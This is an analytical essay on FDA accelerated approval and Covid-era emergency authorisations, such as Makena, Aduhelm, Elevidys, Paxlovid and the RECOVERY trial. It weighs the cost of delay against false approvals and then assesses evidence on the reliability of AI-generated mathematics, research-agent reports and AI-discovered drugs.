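HIV drugs and the leukaemia drug imatinib are the classic successes of accelerated approval, and pembrolizumab (Keytruda) is a more recent one. The FDA approved it for advanced melanoma in September 2014, when a randomised trial was already running, and gave it full approval in December 2015. To and colleagues estimate that 1,596 Americans with previously treated melanoma took it in those 15 months and lived an average of 31 months longer than similar patients on other treatments, a total gain of about 4,100 life-years. Even if this estimate, which is based on medical records, is twice the true benefit, early approval still gained more than 2,000 life-years. Merck, which makes the drug, says accelerated approval made it available about three years sooner, but the dates for this use suggest closer to 15 months.

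Makena, a weekly hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in February 2011 after a trial of about 460 women. Roughly 37% of those who received it gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The confirmatory trial had started in 2009, so it would have met the 2022 law's requirement to be under way. Enrolling about 1,700 women still took until 2018, and most of them were in other countries, where the drug was harder to get than in the US. In the results, released in 2019, 11.0% of women on Makena and 11.5% of women on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks.

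FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, but its manufacturer appealed, and the drug stayed on sale for another 30 months, until April 2023. Pregnant women had been using it for twelve years, the last four after the larger trial found no benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues contrast this with Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer myeloma, which the FDA removed under its new powers seven months after proposing to.

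The FDA approved Aduhelm, for Alzheimer's disease, in June 2021. Biogen had stopped two large trials of the drug early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found a small benefit in one and none in the other. The FDA's outside advisers voted against regular approval, so the agency switched to accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain. Three advisers resigned. The drug could cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for it.

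Biogen had until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial of Aduhelm. But Medicare agreed to pay for the drug only for patients in approved studies, and few people took it (about 2,500 worldwide). In January 2024, less than three years after the approval, Biogen gave up both the drug and the trial. Medicare's decision had limited the damage from the approval, but no one had found out whether Aduhelm worked.

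Allowing nine years for confirmation may have been a bigger mistake in Aduhelm's approval than relying on a surrogate. Lecanemab, which also clears amyloid, won accelerated approval in January 2023, after its large confirmatory trial had finished and found a modest slowing of decline. Full approval followed six months later. Aduhelm's approval would have been much easier to defend if an answer had been due that soon.

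The critics' argument that mistaken approvals tend to get corrected is weaker for a drug that simply doesn't work. A woman who gives birth early on Makena doesn't know from this that the drug is ineffective, since some women give birth early on any treatment. Patients who do well may also credit the drug and fight to keep it. The surgeon who writes for Science-Based Medicine describes debating Avastin on the radio with a patient who believed it was keeping her alive.

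### Duchenne drugs and the gene therapy disputes

Duchenne muscular dystrophy gradually destroys boys' muscles because their bodies make almost none of a protein called dystrophin. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Exondys 51, a drug from Sarepta Therapeutics that makes the body produce a shortened form of the protein. Key FDA staff thought dystrophin had to reach at least 10% of the normal level to make a benefit reasonably likely, but in the trials it stayed below 1%. Ten years later the drug is still on sale without a confirmed benefit. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that two similar drugs had done no better than placebo over 96 weeks, but it still plans to seek full approval for them.

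In 2023 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, a single infusion that costs $3.2 million, for young boys who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The FDA gave Elevidys full approval anyway, citing better results on secondary measures such as how fast boys could get up from the floor. The trial was not designed to support conclusions from those measures. The agency also extended accelerated approval to patients who could no longer walk.

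Several patients died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy. In July 2025 the FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping it. Parents protested, and the agency soon let treatment resume for boys who could walk. Doctors had by then treated nearly 1,000 patients, and a withdrawal would have come too late for them because doctors cannot remove a gene therapy from the body the way they can take a patient off a pill. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence before a gene therapy's wide release, even when the regulator can stop sales at any time.

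Ramachandran (2025) told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran* that the FDA had kept several drugs on the market after failed confirmatory trials. FDA oncologists reply that a drug may work even if its trial failed, because the trial may have been too small or enrolled the wrong patients. This is a reasonable point about an individual drug, but as a general policy it weakens the bargain in which a company can sell its drug early because it accepts the risk of losing the approval later.

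Also in July 2025, the FDA refused accelerated approval for RP1, a modified virus Replimune developed for melanoma that no longer responded to standard immune therapy. According to Science-Based Medicine, tumours shrank in 32.9% of 140 patients who received it with another cancer drug. The agency said the patients were too varied for it to interpret the trial, which had no comparison group. Replimune said that FDA reviewers had not raised these objections earlier. The response rate falls between the medians for drugs that later failed and drugs that later succeeded, so on that number alone the decision could reasonably have gone either way. Changing the requirements late does a separate harm, because companies can't plan the right trial if they don't know what the FDA will accept.

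### Treatments designed for a few patients

Some diseases have too few patients for an ordinary confirmatory trial. Fewer than 150 Americans have Barth syndrome, which damages boys' hearts and slows their growth. The FDA approved Forzinity for it in September 2025 because the drug strengthened patients' leg muscles. The manufacturer had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, but this conflicted with the rule that the trial should already be under way by then. The trial was due to start enrolling patients in early 2026.

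A treatment can also be made for a single person. In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, a gene-editing treatment designed to correct his mutation, which was poisoning him with ammonia. No company could run a trial of such a treatment, because there was nobody else to give it to.

That November, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's biologics centre, proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The disease must have a known biological cause, the treatment must act on that cause, and doctors must know how patients fare without treatment. The developer has to show that the treatment hit its target and that patients improved. If tailored versions of the treatment succeeded in several consecutive patients, the FDA could approve the underlying method. The developer would have to keep tracking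 whether the benefit lasts and whether the treatment causes unintended harm.

Early approval on partial evidence could work well for diseases that kill quickly, where a few survivors are strong evidence. It is riskier for diseases that progress slowly or unevenly. Duchenne has a known cause and the drugs for it had a plausible mechanism, but most of them still have not shown a clear benefit. The results will depend heavily on how large an effect on the target the FDA requires. A strict rule would probably have blocked a drug that restored less than 1% of a missing protein.

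### Provisional release of AI-designed products

An AI-designed drug released under accelerated approval would need a confirmatory trial with enough patients already enrolled to finish on time. Starting the trial before approval is not enough, as Makena showed. The company should also set aside money for the trial in advance, since a start-up whose drug sells badly may be unable to pay for it later.

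The approval could also expire on a fixed date unless the company has shown a benefit. At present, the FDA has to build a case for withdrawal and overcome appeals to take a drug off the market. With an expiry date, the drug would come off the market without FDA action. A good drug's approval might occasionally lapse because its trial was late, so the regulator would need to be able to grant a short extension when early results were promising.

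Surrogate endpoints are less reliable when an AI system has used them to design the drug, so the confirmatory trial should measure something the system did not optimise for, preferably survival or how patients feel.

The number of drugs released provisionally also has to match the number that can be tested afterward. Confirmatory trials have enrolled a median of 520 patients per approval, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*. At that size, 50 AI-designed drugs a year would need 26,000 volunteers. If only 10,000 were available, they would be enough to test 19 drugs. Releasing all 50 would leave most unverified for years, so the regulator would do better to release the 19 most promising and test them properly.

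When one AI system designs many products, the FDA could judge them partly as a group, as it proposes to do with tailored gene therapies. A string of confirmed successes would justify releasing the system's next product sooner. If a product fails, the FDA should review the system's other products in case they share the same flaw. To do that, it would need to know which system designed each product and which patients had received it.

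## Case studies from the Covid-19 pandemic

It usually takes years to learn whether releasing a drug early saved lives or caused deaths. During the Covid-19 pandemic it often took only months, because so many people were ill that large trials filled quickly. Deaths were also so frequent that critics could count the harm from each day of delay.

The FDA released most Covid products under emergency use authorisation, a temporary permission that requires less proof than ordinary approval. By law, it must be reasonable to believe that a product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency has to consider controlled trials only "if available" (FDA, 2020). In practice, the FDA asked for very different amounts of evidence. It waited for a trial with more than 43,000 participants before authorising the first vaccine, but it authorised an old malaria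 drug based on laboratory tests and two brief early reports on patients.

| Step | Pfizer vaccine | Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral pill |
|---|---|---|
| Main trial begins | 27 July 2020 | July 2021 |
| First positive result | 9 November 2020 | 5 November 2021 |
| Application to the FDA | 20 November 2020 | Week of 15 November 2021 |
| US authorisation | 11 December 2020 | 22 December 2021 |
| Time from application to authorisation | 3 weeks | About 5 weeks |

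### The first vaccine

Moderna finished designing its vaccine on 13 January 2020. Almost all of the next eleven months went into testing the vaccine and preparing to make it. The FDA authorised it a week after Pfizer's.

Pfizer had planned to consider applying to the FDA once 32 people in its trial had caught Covid, but it waited for 94, according to a passage by the journalist Brendan Borrell in Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022). It then spent 11 more days collecting safety data, because the FDA wanted two months of follow-up. By the time it applied, Pfizer (2020) had counted 170 cases and put the vaccine's efficacy at 95%.

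The economist Garett Jones claimed that releasing the vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Math of FDA Delay* (2020), Tabarrok put US deaths that December at 2,000 to 3,000 a day. At 2,500 a day, it takes 40 days to reach 100,000 deaths, so Jones's figure would require almost every American to have been immune 40 days sooner. Borrell, quoted in Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022), thinks the FDA could hardly have cut more than a week from its review, which is about how much faster Britain was. He adds that nobody knows how many doses Pfizer would have had by the end of October.

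Tabarrok answers that a slow rollout doesn't remove the harm of delay, because authorising a vaccine a week late makes every later vaccination a week late. That is true only if companies wait for authorisation before manufacturing, and they didn't. Operation Warp Speed, a $20 billion federal programme, helped them manufacture vaccines while they were still testing them. Earlier authorisation would have released the doses already in storage but would not have sped up production of the rest. By the end of December, companies had distributed at least 14 million doses in the US, enough for two doses each for about 2% of the population.

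With so few doses, the benefit depended heavily on who got them. In *The FDA's Invisible Graveyard During the Pandemic*, Ceonzo reports that Claus Kadelka, a mathematician at Iowa State University, estimated that vaccinating nursing homes earlier would have saved 6,000 to 10,000 lives. That is at most a tenth of Jones's figure, but still a large loss for a delay of a few weeks. The FDA could have avoided some of these deaths without weakening the trial. Under a compassionate use programme, which lets doctors give an unapproved product to patients in need, nursing homes could have started vaccinating while Pfizer finished gathering its data. Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, wanted the companies to apply for one.

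Defenders of the FDA's caution usually argue that people would have refused a vaccine they thought had been rushed. Bringing a vaccine forward by a week gives everyone one more week of protection. If the haste made another 2% of people refuse it for a year, that would roughly cancel the gain. Ceonzo replies that millions refused it even after the full review. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since a shorter review might have led more people to refuse.

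Evidence on harm from the vaccines themselves is disputed, but the numbers are small. An FDA memo by Vinay Prasad attributed at least ten children's deaths to Covid vaccines. Science-Based Medicine reports that the agency's own scientists had linked probably two to five deaths to the vaccines, and possibly none.

### Mulligan's estimate and challenge trials

Mulligan estimated the cost of a six-month delay to a Covid vaccine in the US. The simpler version of the estimate multiplies 250,000 deaths by 90% effectiveness and by $2.1 million per death, which gives $0.47 trillion. The usual value of a statistical life is nearly five times as high, but Mulligan lowered it because the people who died of Covid would otherwise have had about four healthy years left on average, compared with 19 for the general population.

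The second version adds what people gave up to avoid infection. Mulligan estimated that shutting down all nonessential activity would cost $4.3 trillion per six months, and assumed that a vaccine would recover between an eighth and two-fifths of that. Adding deaths brings the total to between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion. Most of it is the cost of avoiding infection, which earlier estimates of deaths from delay leave out. Mulligan also points out that closing schools and skipping medical appointments were themselves untested health measures, which people used because they had no vaccine.

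Mulligan uses six months as a round number for illustration and invites readers to scale it. For the FDA's actual three-week review, the same method gives 26,000 deaths and a total cost of $80 billion to $240 billion. Like Tabarrok, Mulligan assumes that a delay in approval pushes back manufacturing and distribution by the same amount, so these figures are much too high for a review that took place while the factories were running. The method is better suited to estimating the value of Warp Speed. In March 2020 experts expected a vaccine to take 12 to 18 months, and it took nine. A gain of even three months would be worth at least $340 billion, or 17 times the programme's cost.

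Human challenge trials might have saved more time, but only if the FDA had accepted a shorter safety follow-up or Pfizer had started vaccinating thousands of volunteers sooner to collect safety data. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers to the virus instead of waiting for them to catch it. This could have shortened the 15 weeks, from late July to early November, that Pfizer waited for enough infections. But it would not have sped up the safety data, which were not ready until mid-November.

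*This was the fastest vaccine rollout ever*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a way to estimate how many deaths such a speed-up would have prevented. It shifts the US vaccination schedule earlier in four-week steps, as far as January 2020, and assumes that full vaccination would cut deaths to a sixteenth. On Mulligan's simpler assumptions, a vaccine two months sooner would have prevented about 75,000 deaths. Both calculations depend on doses also being available two months sooner, and no doses existed in January 2020.

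### Paxlovid and the 65,000 courses

Paxlovid looks like the clearest case of a delay that killed people. Pfizer stopped enrolling patients in its trial because the early results were so good, and Americans then waited 47 days for the drug. Ceonzo argues that if it was unethical to keep giving trial patients a placebo, it was wrong to withhold the pills from everyone else, and says the wait probably caused thousands of deaths.

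The early analysis covered 1,219 patients (Medicines Patent Pool, 2021). The final results, which Pfizer (2021) announced on 14 December, covered 2,246 and were almost identical, with 88% fewer hospitalisations or deaths among patients treated within five days of their first symptoms. The extra month of data therefore added little. However, the FDA was not slow by international standards, since Pfizer was still seeking British authorisation on the day the FDA authorised the drug.

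The FDA authorised Paxlovid five weeks after Pfizer applied. Mulligan's figure of 500,000 Covid deaths a year is about 1,370 a day, or 48,000 over five weeks. If the FDA had authorised the drug on the day Pfizer applied, all of those patients had taken it in time, and it had prevented 88% of deaths, it would have saved about 42,000 people.

But there was very little Paxlovid. South Carolina DHEC's *FDA Approves COVID-19 Treatment Pill for Home Use* (2021) reports that only 180,000 courses existed worldwide, with 60,000 to 70,000 of them for the US. If 1% to 2% of high-risk patients would have died without treatment, 65,000 courses would have saved about 600 to 1,100 people.

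| Authorisation five weeks sooner | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Enough pills for everyone | 42,000 |
| The 65,000 courses that existed | 600 to 1,100 |
| The same courses, if other patients would have used them all in January | Close to 0 |

The limit on supply reduces the estimate by more than 97%. Ceonzo's "thousands" could be right only if at least 3.5% of the patients would have died without the drug.

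The last row shows a difference between pills and vaccines. Someone vaccinated a week early gets an extra week of protection, but a course of pills treats only one infection. While pills are scarce, using them in November means other patients go without in January, so earlier authorisation would have changed which patients survived more than it changed how many did.

Earlier manufacturing could have saved far more people. FDAnews' *Pfizer Inks $5.29 Billion Pact With U.S. to Supply COVID-19 Antiviral* reports that the government ordered 10 million courses for $5.3 billion the same week Pfizer applied. Full delivery took until the following summer. If those courses had all gone to patients with a 1% risk of death, they would have prevented about 88,000 deaths. If preventing a death is worth $2.1 million, paying for the courses before the trial had finished would have been worthwhile even if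 the drug had only a 3% chance of working. If they had prevented a tenth as many deaths, a 30% chance of working would have been enough.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine

Britain authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine at the end of December 2020 and gave it to millions of people within two months. The FDA signalled that it wanted more data from a US trial first. An opinion piece in Fortune (2021) called this delay "indefensible" when thousands of Americans were dying every day. In April 2021, a Cato Institute column argued that insisting on the extra trial had already deprived Americans of millions of shots of the vaccine, which the FDA never authorised.

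The critics have a good case for the first months of 2021, when many Americans who wanted a vaccine couldn't get one. After that, another vaccine would have added little, because anyone could get Pfizer's or Moderna's.

European regulators later linked AstraZeneca's vaccine to rare and sometimes fatal blood clots. That risk would have made it a poor choice for young adults once they had an alternative. It doesn't vindicate the FDA's decision to wait for the US trial, though, because the trial was too small to be likely to detect the clots.

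### Hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma

The FDA also authorised some treatments too soon. On 28 March 2020, it authorised the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for hospitalised Covid patients who could not join a trial. President Trump had promoted both drugs at a press briefing nine days earlier. The drugs had stopped the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients and a French one on 20 described benefits, but neither provided a good comparison with untreated people.

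The FDA revoked the authorisation 79 days later. Its pharmacologists had found that the laboratory argument was based on the wrong drug concentrations, and that the drugs would act on the virus in patients only at a toxic dose. A large British trial had also found no benefit, and doctors were reporting serious heart problems. The revocation was quick compared with the twelve years it took to remove Makena, but BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* notes that it came more than six weeks after the agency first raised safety concerns.

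Convalescent plasma is blood plasma from people who have recovered from an infection, given to patients for its antibodies. The FDA authorised it on 23 August 2020, based on an analysis that compared patients who got plasma rich in antibodies with patients who got plasma with fewer antibodies, and that had no untreated group. NIH's *The COVID-19 Treatment Guidelines Panel's Statement on the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) reports that the two groups had similar survival after seven days. Among patients not on a ventilator, 11% of the first group died and 14% of the second.

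FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn announced that convalescent plasma would save 35 of every 100 patients. The data supported a figure of about three, according to CIDRAP, and Hahn apologised for confusing a relative reduction with an absolute one. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, a randomised trial of 11,558 patients, later showed that even the lower figure was wrong, since 24% died with plasma and 24% without it.

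Plasma rarely caused serious side effects, so the authorisation probably killed few people directly, and the greater loss was information. *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on virus* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that by August more than 70,000 Americans had received plasma under an early-access programme that could not show whether it worked. That is six times as many patients as the randomised trial needed. If doctors had chosen at random who got plasma, which would have been fair while supplies were short, the US could have learned whether it worked before the FDA authorised it.

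### The RECOVERY trial

RECOVERY, the British trial that tested plasma, had already tested hydroxychloroquine. It began assigning patients to that drug on 25 March 2020, three days before the FDA's authorisation, and produced a result on 5 June. Eleven days later, its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a steroid costing about £5 per patient, saved lives.

The trial was fast because it required little work from doctors. Staff at 176 hospitals entered each patient on a website, which assigned a treatment at random. They filled in one follow-up form when the patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days, and national records supplied most of the other data. Several drugs shared a comparison group, so each new drug needed fewer extra patients. The results below come from Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) for dexamethasone and Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) for hydroxychloroquine.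 A rate ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with the drug.

| Treatment | Patients on the drug / usual care | Died within 28 days, drug / usual care | Rate ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 / 3,155 | 27.0% / 25.0% | 1.09 (0.97 to 1.23) |
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 2,104 / 4,321 | 22.9% / 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |
| — on a ventilator | 324 / 683 | 29.3% / 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
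| — on oxygen only | 1,279 / 2,604 | 23.3% / 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| — on neither | 501 / 1,034 | 17.8% / 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. Patients who took hydroxychloroquine stayed in hospital for a median of 16 days, compared with 13 for those who did not, though the result does not prove that the drug killed anyone.

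Before these results, doctors were making both kinds of error. Many gave hydroxychloroquine, which didn't work, while many guidelines advised against steroids, which did. One trial corrected both errors within two weeks without accepting weaker evidence. Its organisers aimed for 90% power with a stricter significance threshold than usual (1% instead of 5%). They could still work fast because they enrolled about 140 patients a day.

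The trial also found that dexamethasone did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them. A regulator who had correctly guessed that the drug worked and released it for everyone in March would therefore have exposed some patients to needless risk.

Waiting for proof still led to deaths. By the percentages in the table, about 160 of the patients on oxygen or ventilators who received usual care would have survived with dexamethasone. More died outside the trial. But nobody could have known in March that doctors should give dexamethasone and avoid hydroxychloroquine. According to BBC Science Focus' *Low-cost steroid dexamethasone a 'major breakthrough' in cutting COVID-19 deaths*, the National Health Service made the drug available for these patients the same afternoon the result was announced.

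### Why other diseases are harder

RECOVERY enrolled 11,303 patients in under twelve weeks because one disease had filled the hospitals. Makena's confirmatory trial took nine years to enrol less than a sixth as many. Covid also killed quickly, so 28 days of follow-up were enough, whereas a trial in Alzheimer's disease or early cancer needs years. Pfizer's vaccine trial recorded its 170 cases in under four months only because the virus was so widespread.

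Governments also paid for much of the work, including manufacturing that would have been wasted if the vaccines had failed. They are unlikely to do that for an ordinary drug, and with fewer deaths at stake it would often be a bad use of money.

Another advantage of dexamethasone was that doctors had used it for decades, so they knew its side effects and hospitals had it in stock. A new molecule from an AI system has no such record and would first need early-phase safety trials. The nearest AI equivalent is an existing drug that a system picks for a new use, as Co-Scientist did for liver scarring. If the new use were severe pneumonia, a trial like RECOVERY could test the drug within months, provided enough hospitals took part.

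## Test records of AI-generated proofs, hypotheses and drugs

Even RECOVERY, an efficient trial, needed thousands of patients, so hospitals could not run a trial like it for every treatment an AI system suggests. How much testing a suggestion should get depends on its prior probability. Judging by the evidence so far, that probability ranges from more than 99% for some AI-generated proofs to less than 10% for new AI-generated drugs.

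A success rate also depends on how much the results were filtered before they were counted. If a company tries its system on 4,000 problems and publishes 400 answers, nearly all of them correct, the success rate is close to 100% of the published answers but about 10% of the problems tried. A reviewer who sees only the published answers needs the first figure, while someone deciding whether to give the system another problem needs the second.

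### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 that the model had tried according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

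Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only the fatal errors found within a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expects people to find more. A random audit would give a much better estimate. If experts read 50 randomly chosen manuscripts line by line and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors would very probably be below 6%.

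About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable code in Lean, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, so a computer has not checked it. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. By this count, about 250 manuscripts, or 35%, have code for the main result. OpenAI's figure was higher, at 300 out of 719, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

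An earlier test is easier to interpret because it had a fixed number of problems. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians posed ten research problems under the name First Proof. OpenAI thinks one of its internal models solved at least five. The company's researchers at first believed another proof too, but later judged it wrong. So about one in six of the proofs that at first convinced them was false, though six is a very small sample. Five was a good score at the time. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models.

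Other releases give no failure count. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which no one had improved the main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, readers can't tell from the ten proofs how often the model succeeds, though the omission doesn't make the proofs any less correct.

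A wrong proof causes few deaths because someone has to turn the theorem into a method, build the method into a product and test the product before it reaches a patient. A false theorem would probably cause a visible failure along the way. The main loss is the time of mathematicians, including those who build on the false result before anyone notices. The exception is a proof that replaces a safety test. If a hospital relied on a proof that the software in a radiotherapy machine could never exceed the prescribed dose, a mistake in the proof could kill patients. The hospital should insist on a computer-checked version and have a person confirm that the computer-checked theorem is the right one.

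### Laboratory hypotheses

The evidence on laboratory hypotheses consists mostly of single cases. Co-Scientist picked three drugs for liver scarring, and two of them worked, while neither of the two drugs Gary Peltz picked did. This is a good result for the system, but luck could easily explain it. If two of the five drugs were going to work and the system had no more skill than Peltz, both would have been among its three picks 30% of the time.

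The superbug case shows a different ability, ranking explanations. Co-Scientist offered five and ranked the right one first, which a random ordering would do one time in five. A team testing the five one at a time would need three experiments on average to reach the right one in random order, but only one in Co-Scientist's order. If each experiment took a year, the ranking would save an average of two years without anyone accepting weaker evidence.

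Neither case gives a reliable estimate of how often the system is right, because Google DeepMind chose which cases to publicise. A fair test would fix a list of, say, 50 unpublished findings in advance and count how often the system ranked the right explanation first. Laboratories have plenty of unpublished findings, so this test would be cheap compared with almost any drug trial.

A wrong hypothesis mostly wastes laboratory time, as long as somebody tests it before a doctor acts on it. A correct hypothesis about antibiotic resistance might lead to a drug ten years later, and if it sits untested for two years, the drug arrives two years late. The harm from waiting is harder to see, because nobody can identify the drug or the patients who die as a result of the delay.

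### Audits of research agents

A research agent is an AI system that searches the literature, writes code to analyse data and reports its conclusions, with little human help. Kosmos, made by Edison Scientific, works on a question and a dataset for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and running about 166 data analyses. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists whether each was right. The scientists did not see the code or papers behind the statements and had to redo the analysis or find support themselves.

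They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The table shows the published percentage for each kind of statement and the count it implies.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Summary of published research | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

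The interpretations, which a doctor or drug company would most want to use, were the least accurate. There were only 19 of them, so the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Some of the disagreements may not be errors by Kosmos, since competent scientists can analyse the same data differently and get different answers.

The average report had seven wrong statements out of 34, so 79.4% were correct. If a conclusion needs five statements to be true, and each has a 79.4% chance independent of the others, all five will be true only 32% of the time.

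In one run, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, a state that protects the brain from injury. It matched the human researchers' unpublished results almost exactly. It also concluded that the brain was recycling certain molecules rather than making new ones. The data showed chemical levels at a single moment, so they could not settle the question, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge. A reader who saw that Kosmos got the measurements right might well have trusted its interpretation too.

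Checking such a report thoroughly by redoing all 166 data analyses would take a scientist about two months of full-time work, at the two hours per analysis that Mitchener and colleagues assume. A checker can save time by starting from the code, because Kosmos links each statement to the analysis or paper behind it. Checking only the statements that the conclusion depends on would save more time.

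Edison, the company that sells Kosmos, ran this audit and chose the three reports, which it calls representative. It also describes seven discoveries by Kosmos, three of which reproduced findings that scientists had already made. The 102 statements are better evidence of how often Kosmos is right than these seven discoveries, which show what it can do at its best.

Larger audits are becoming possible. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) introduced an automated procedure for judging the integrity of papers written by AI systems. The biggest audit so far covers only one narrow error: Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to papers that don't exist. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had such a reference, compared with one in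 2,828 in 2023. The sharpest rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. A fabricated reference doesn't prove that a paper's findings are wrong, but it suggests that the authors published something they hadn't checked.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

AI can help choose a target in the body, design a molecule that acts on it, or predict how the molecule will behave. A company may use AI for one or all of these steps, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI use makes a drug "AI-discovered". The FDA's approval records do not classify drugs by whether AI played a part.

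Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for lung scarring, has one of the strongest claims to being called AI-generated. Generative AI proposed both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK that nobody had linked to scarring before, according to one of the trial's lead investigators. Zasocitinib has a weaker claim. Researchers already knew its target, and Nimbus relied partly on physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, rejects the description "first AI-approved drug" for a compound the company identified in 2020.

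A drug's prior chance of success depends on whether existing drugs already use its target. When the target is new, nobody knows whether blocking the protein will help patients, so even a perfectly designed molecule may fail. Most of that uncertainty is gone for a target that existing drugs use, and AI only has to produce a better molecule. An average success rate for all "AI drugs" combines both kinds, so it will rise or fall as companies choose safer or riskier targets, even if the software stays the same.

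### Success rates by trial phase

The most widely cited figures come from the consultancy BCG. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) looked at drugs from companies built around AI. By December 2023, 21 of the 24 drugs that had completed phase I had succeeded (88%). Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024) puts the phase I success rate for other drugs at 40% to 65%. In phase II, about 40% of the AI-discovered drugs succeeded, roughly the industry's usual rate.

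IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, gives a newer figure of 75% for the phase I success rate of AI-enabled drugs at small companies over the latest three years. It describes this as a benefit over similar companies that did not use AI, but only among small companies.

| Group | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in general, according to the FDA | About 70% | About 33% |
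| Historical averages in the BCG study | 40% to 65% | About 40% |
| AI-discovered drugs, up to December 2023 | 21 of 24 (88%) | About 40% |
| AI-enabled drugs at small companies, latest three years | 75% | — |

Whether AI drugs do much better in phase I therefore depends partly on the baseline used for comparison. IQVIA's 75% is well above the BCG study's historical range but only slightly above the FDA's general figure of 70%. The 88% is also uncertain, because 21 successes out of 24 are compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 96%.

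Phase I mostly tests safety and dose, so a high pass rate there is little evidence that a drug will help anyone. The BCG study interprets its result as evidence that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties, which fits both the high pass rate in phase I and the ordinary one in phase II. Fewer failures in phase I still help, because they spare volunteers from bad drugs and free places in trials for other candidates.

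Nobody has measured a phase III success rate for AI-designed drugs. If they pass phases I and II at the rates in the table and phase III at the usual 25% to 30%, about 7% to 11% of those entering phase I will pass all three, compared with about 6% of drugs in general. Most of this advantage would disappear if the true phase I and phase II rates were 75% and 33%, which the evidence doesn't rule out.

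A modest improvement in the phase II success rate will take a long time to confirm. Distinguishing a true rate of 40% from the usual 33% would take about 360 completed trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count, presented at a cancer conference this year, of 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase I. If AI had doubled the phase II rate to 66%, about 16 trials would probably be enough to detect the change.

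### Rentosertib, zasocitinib and the failures

Rentosertib's small, randomised phase II trial enrolled 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, at 22 hospitals in China and treated them for 12 weeks. The main sign of benefit was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

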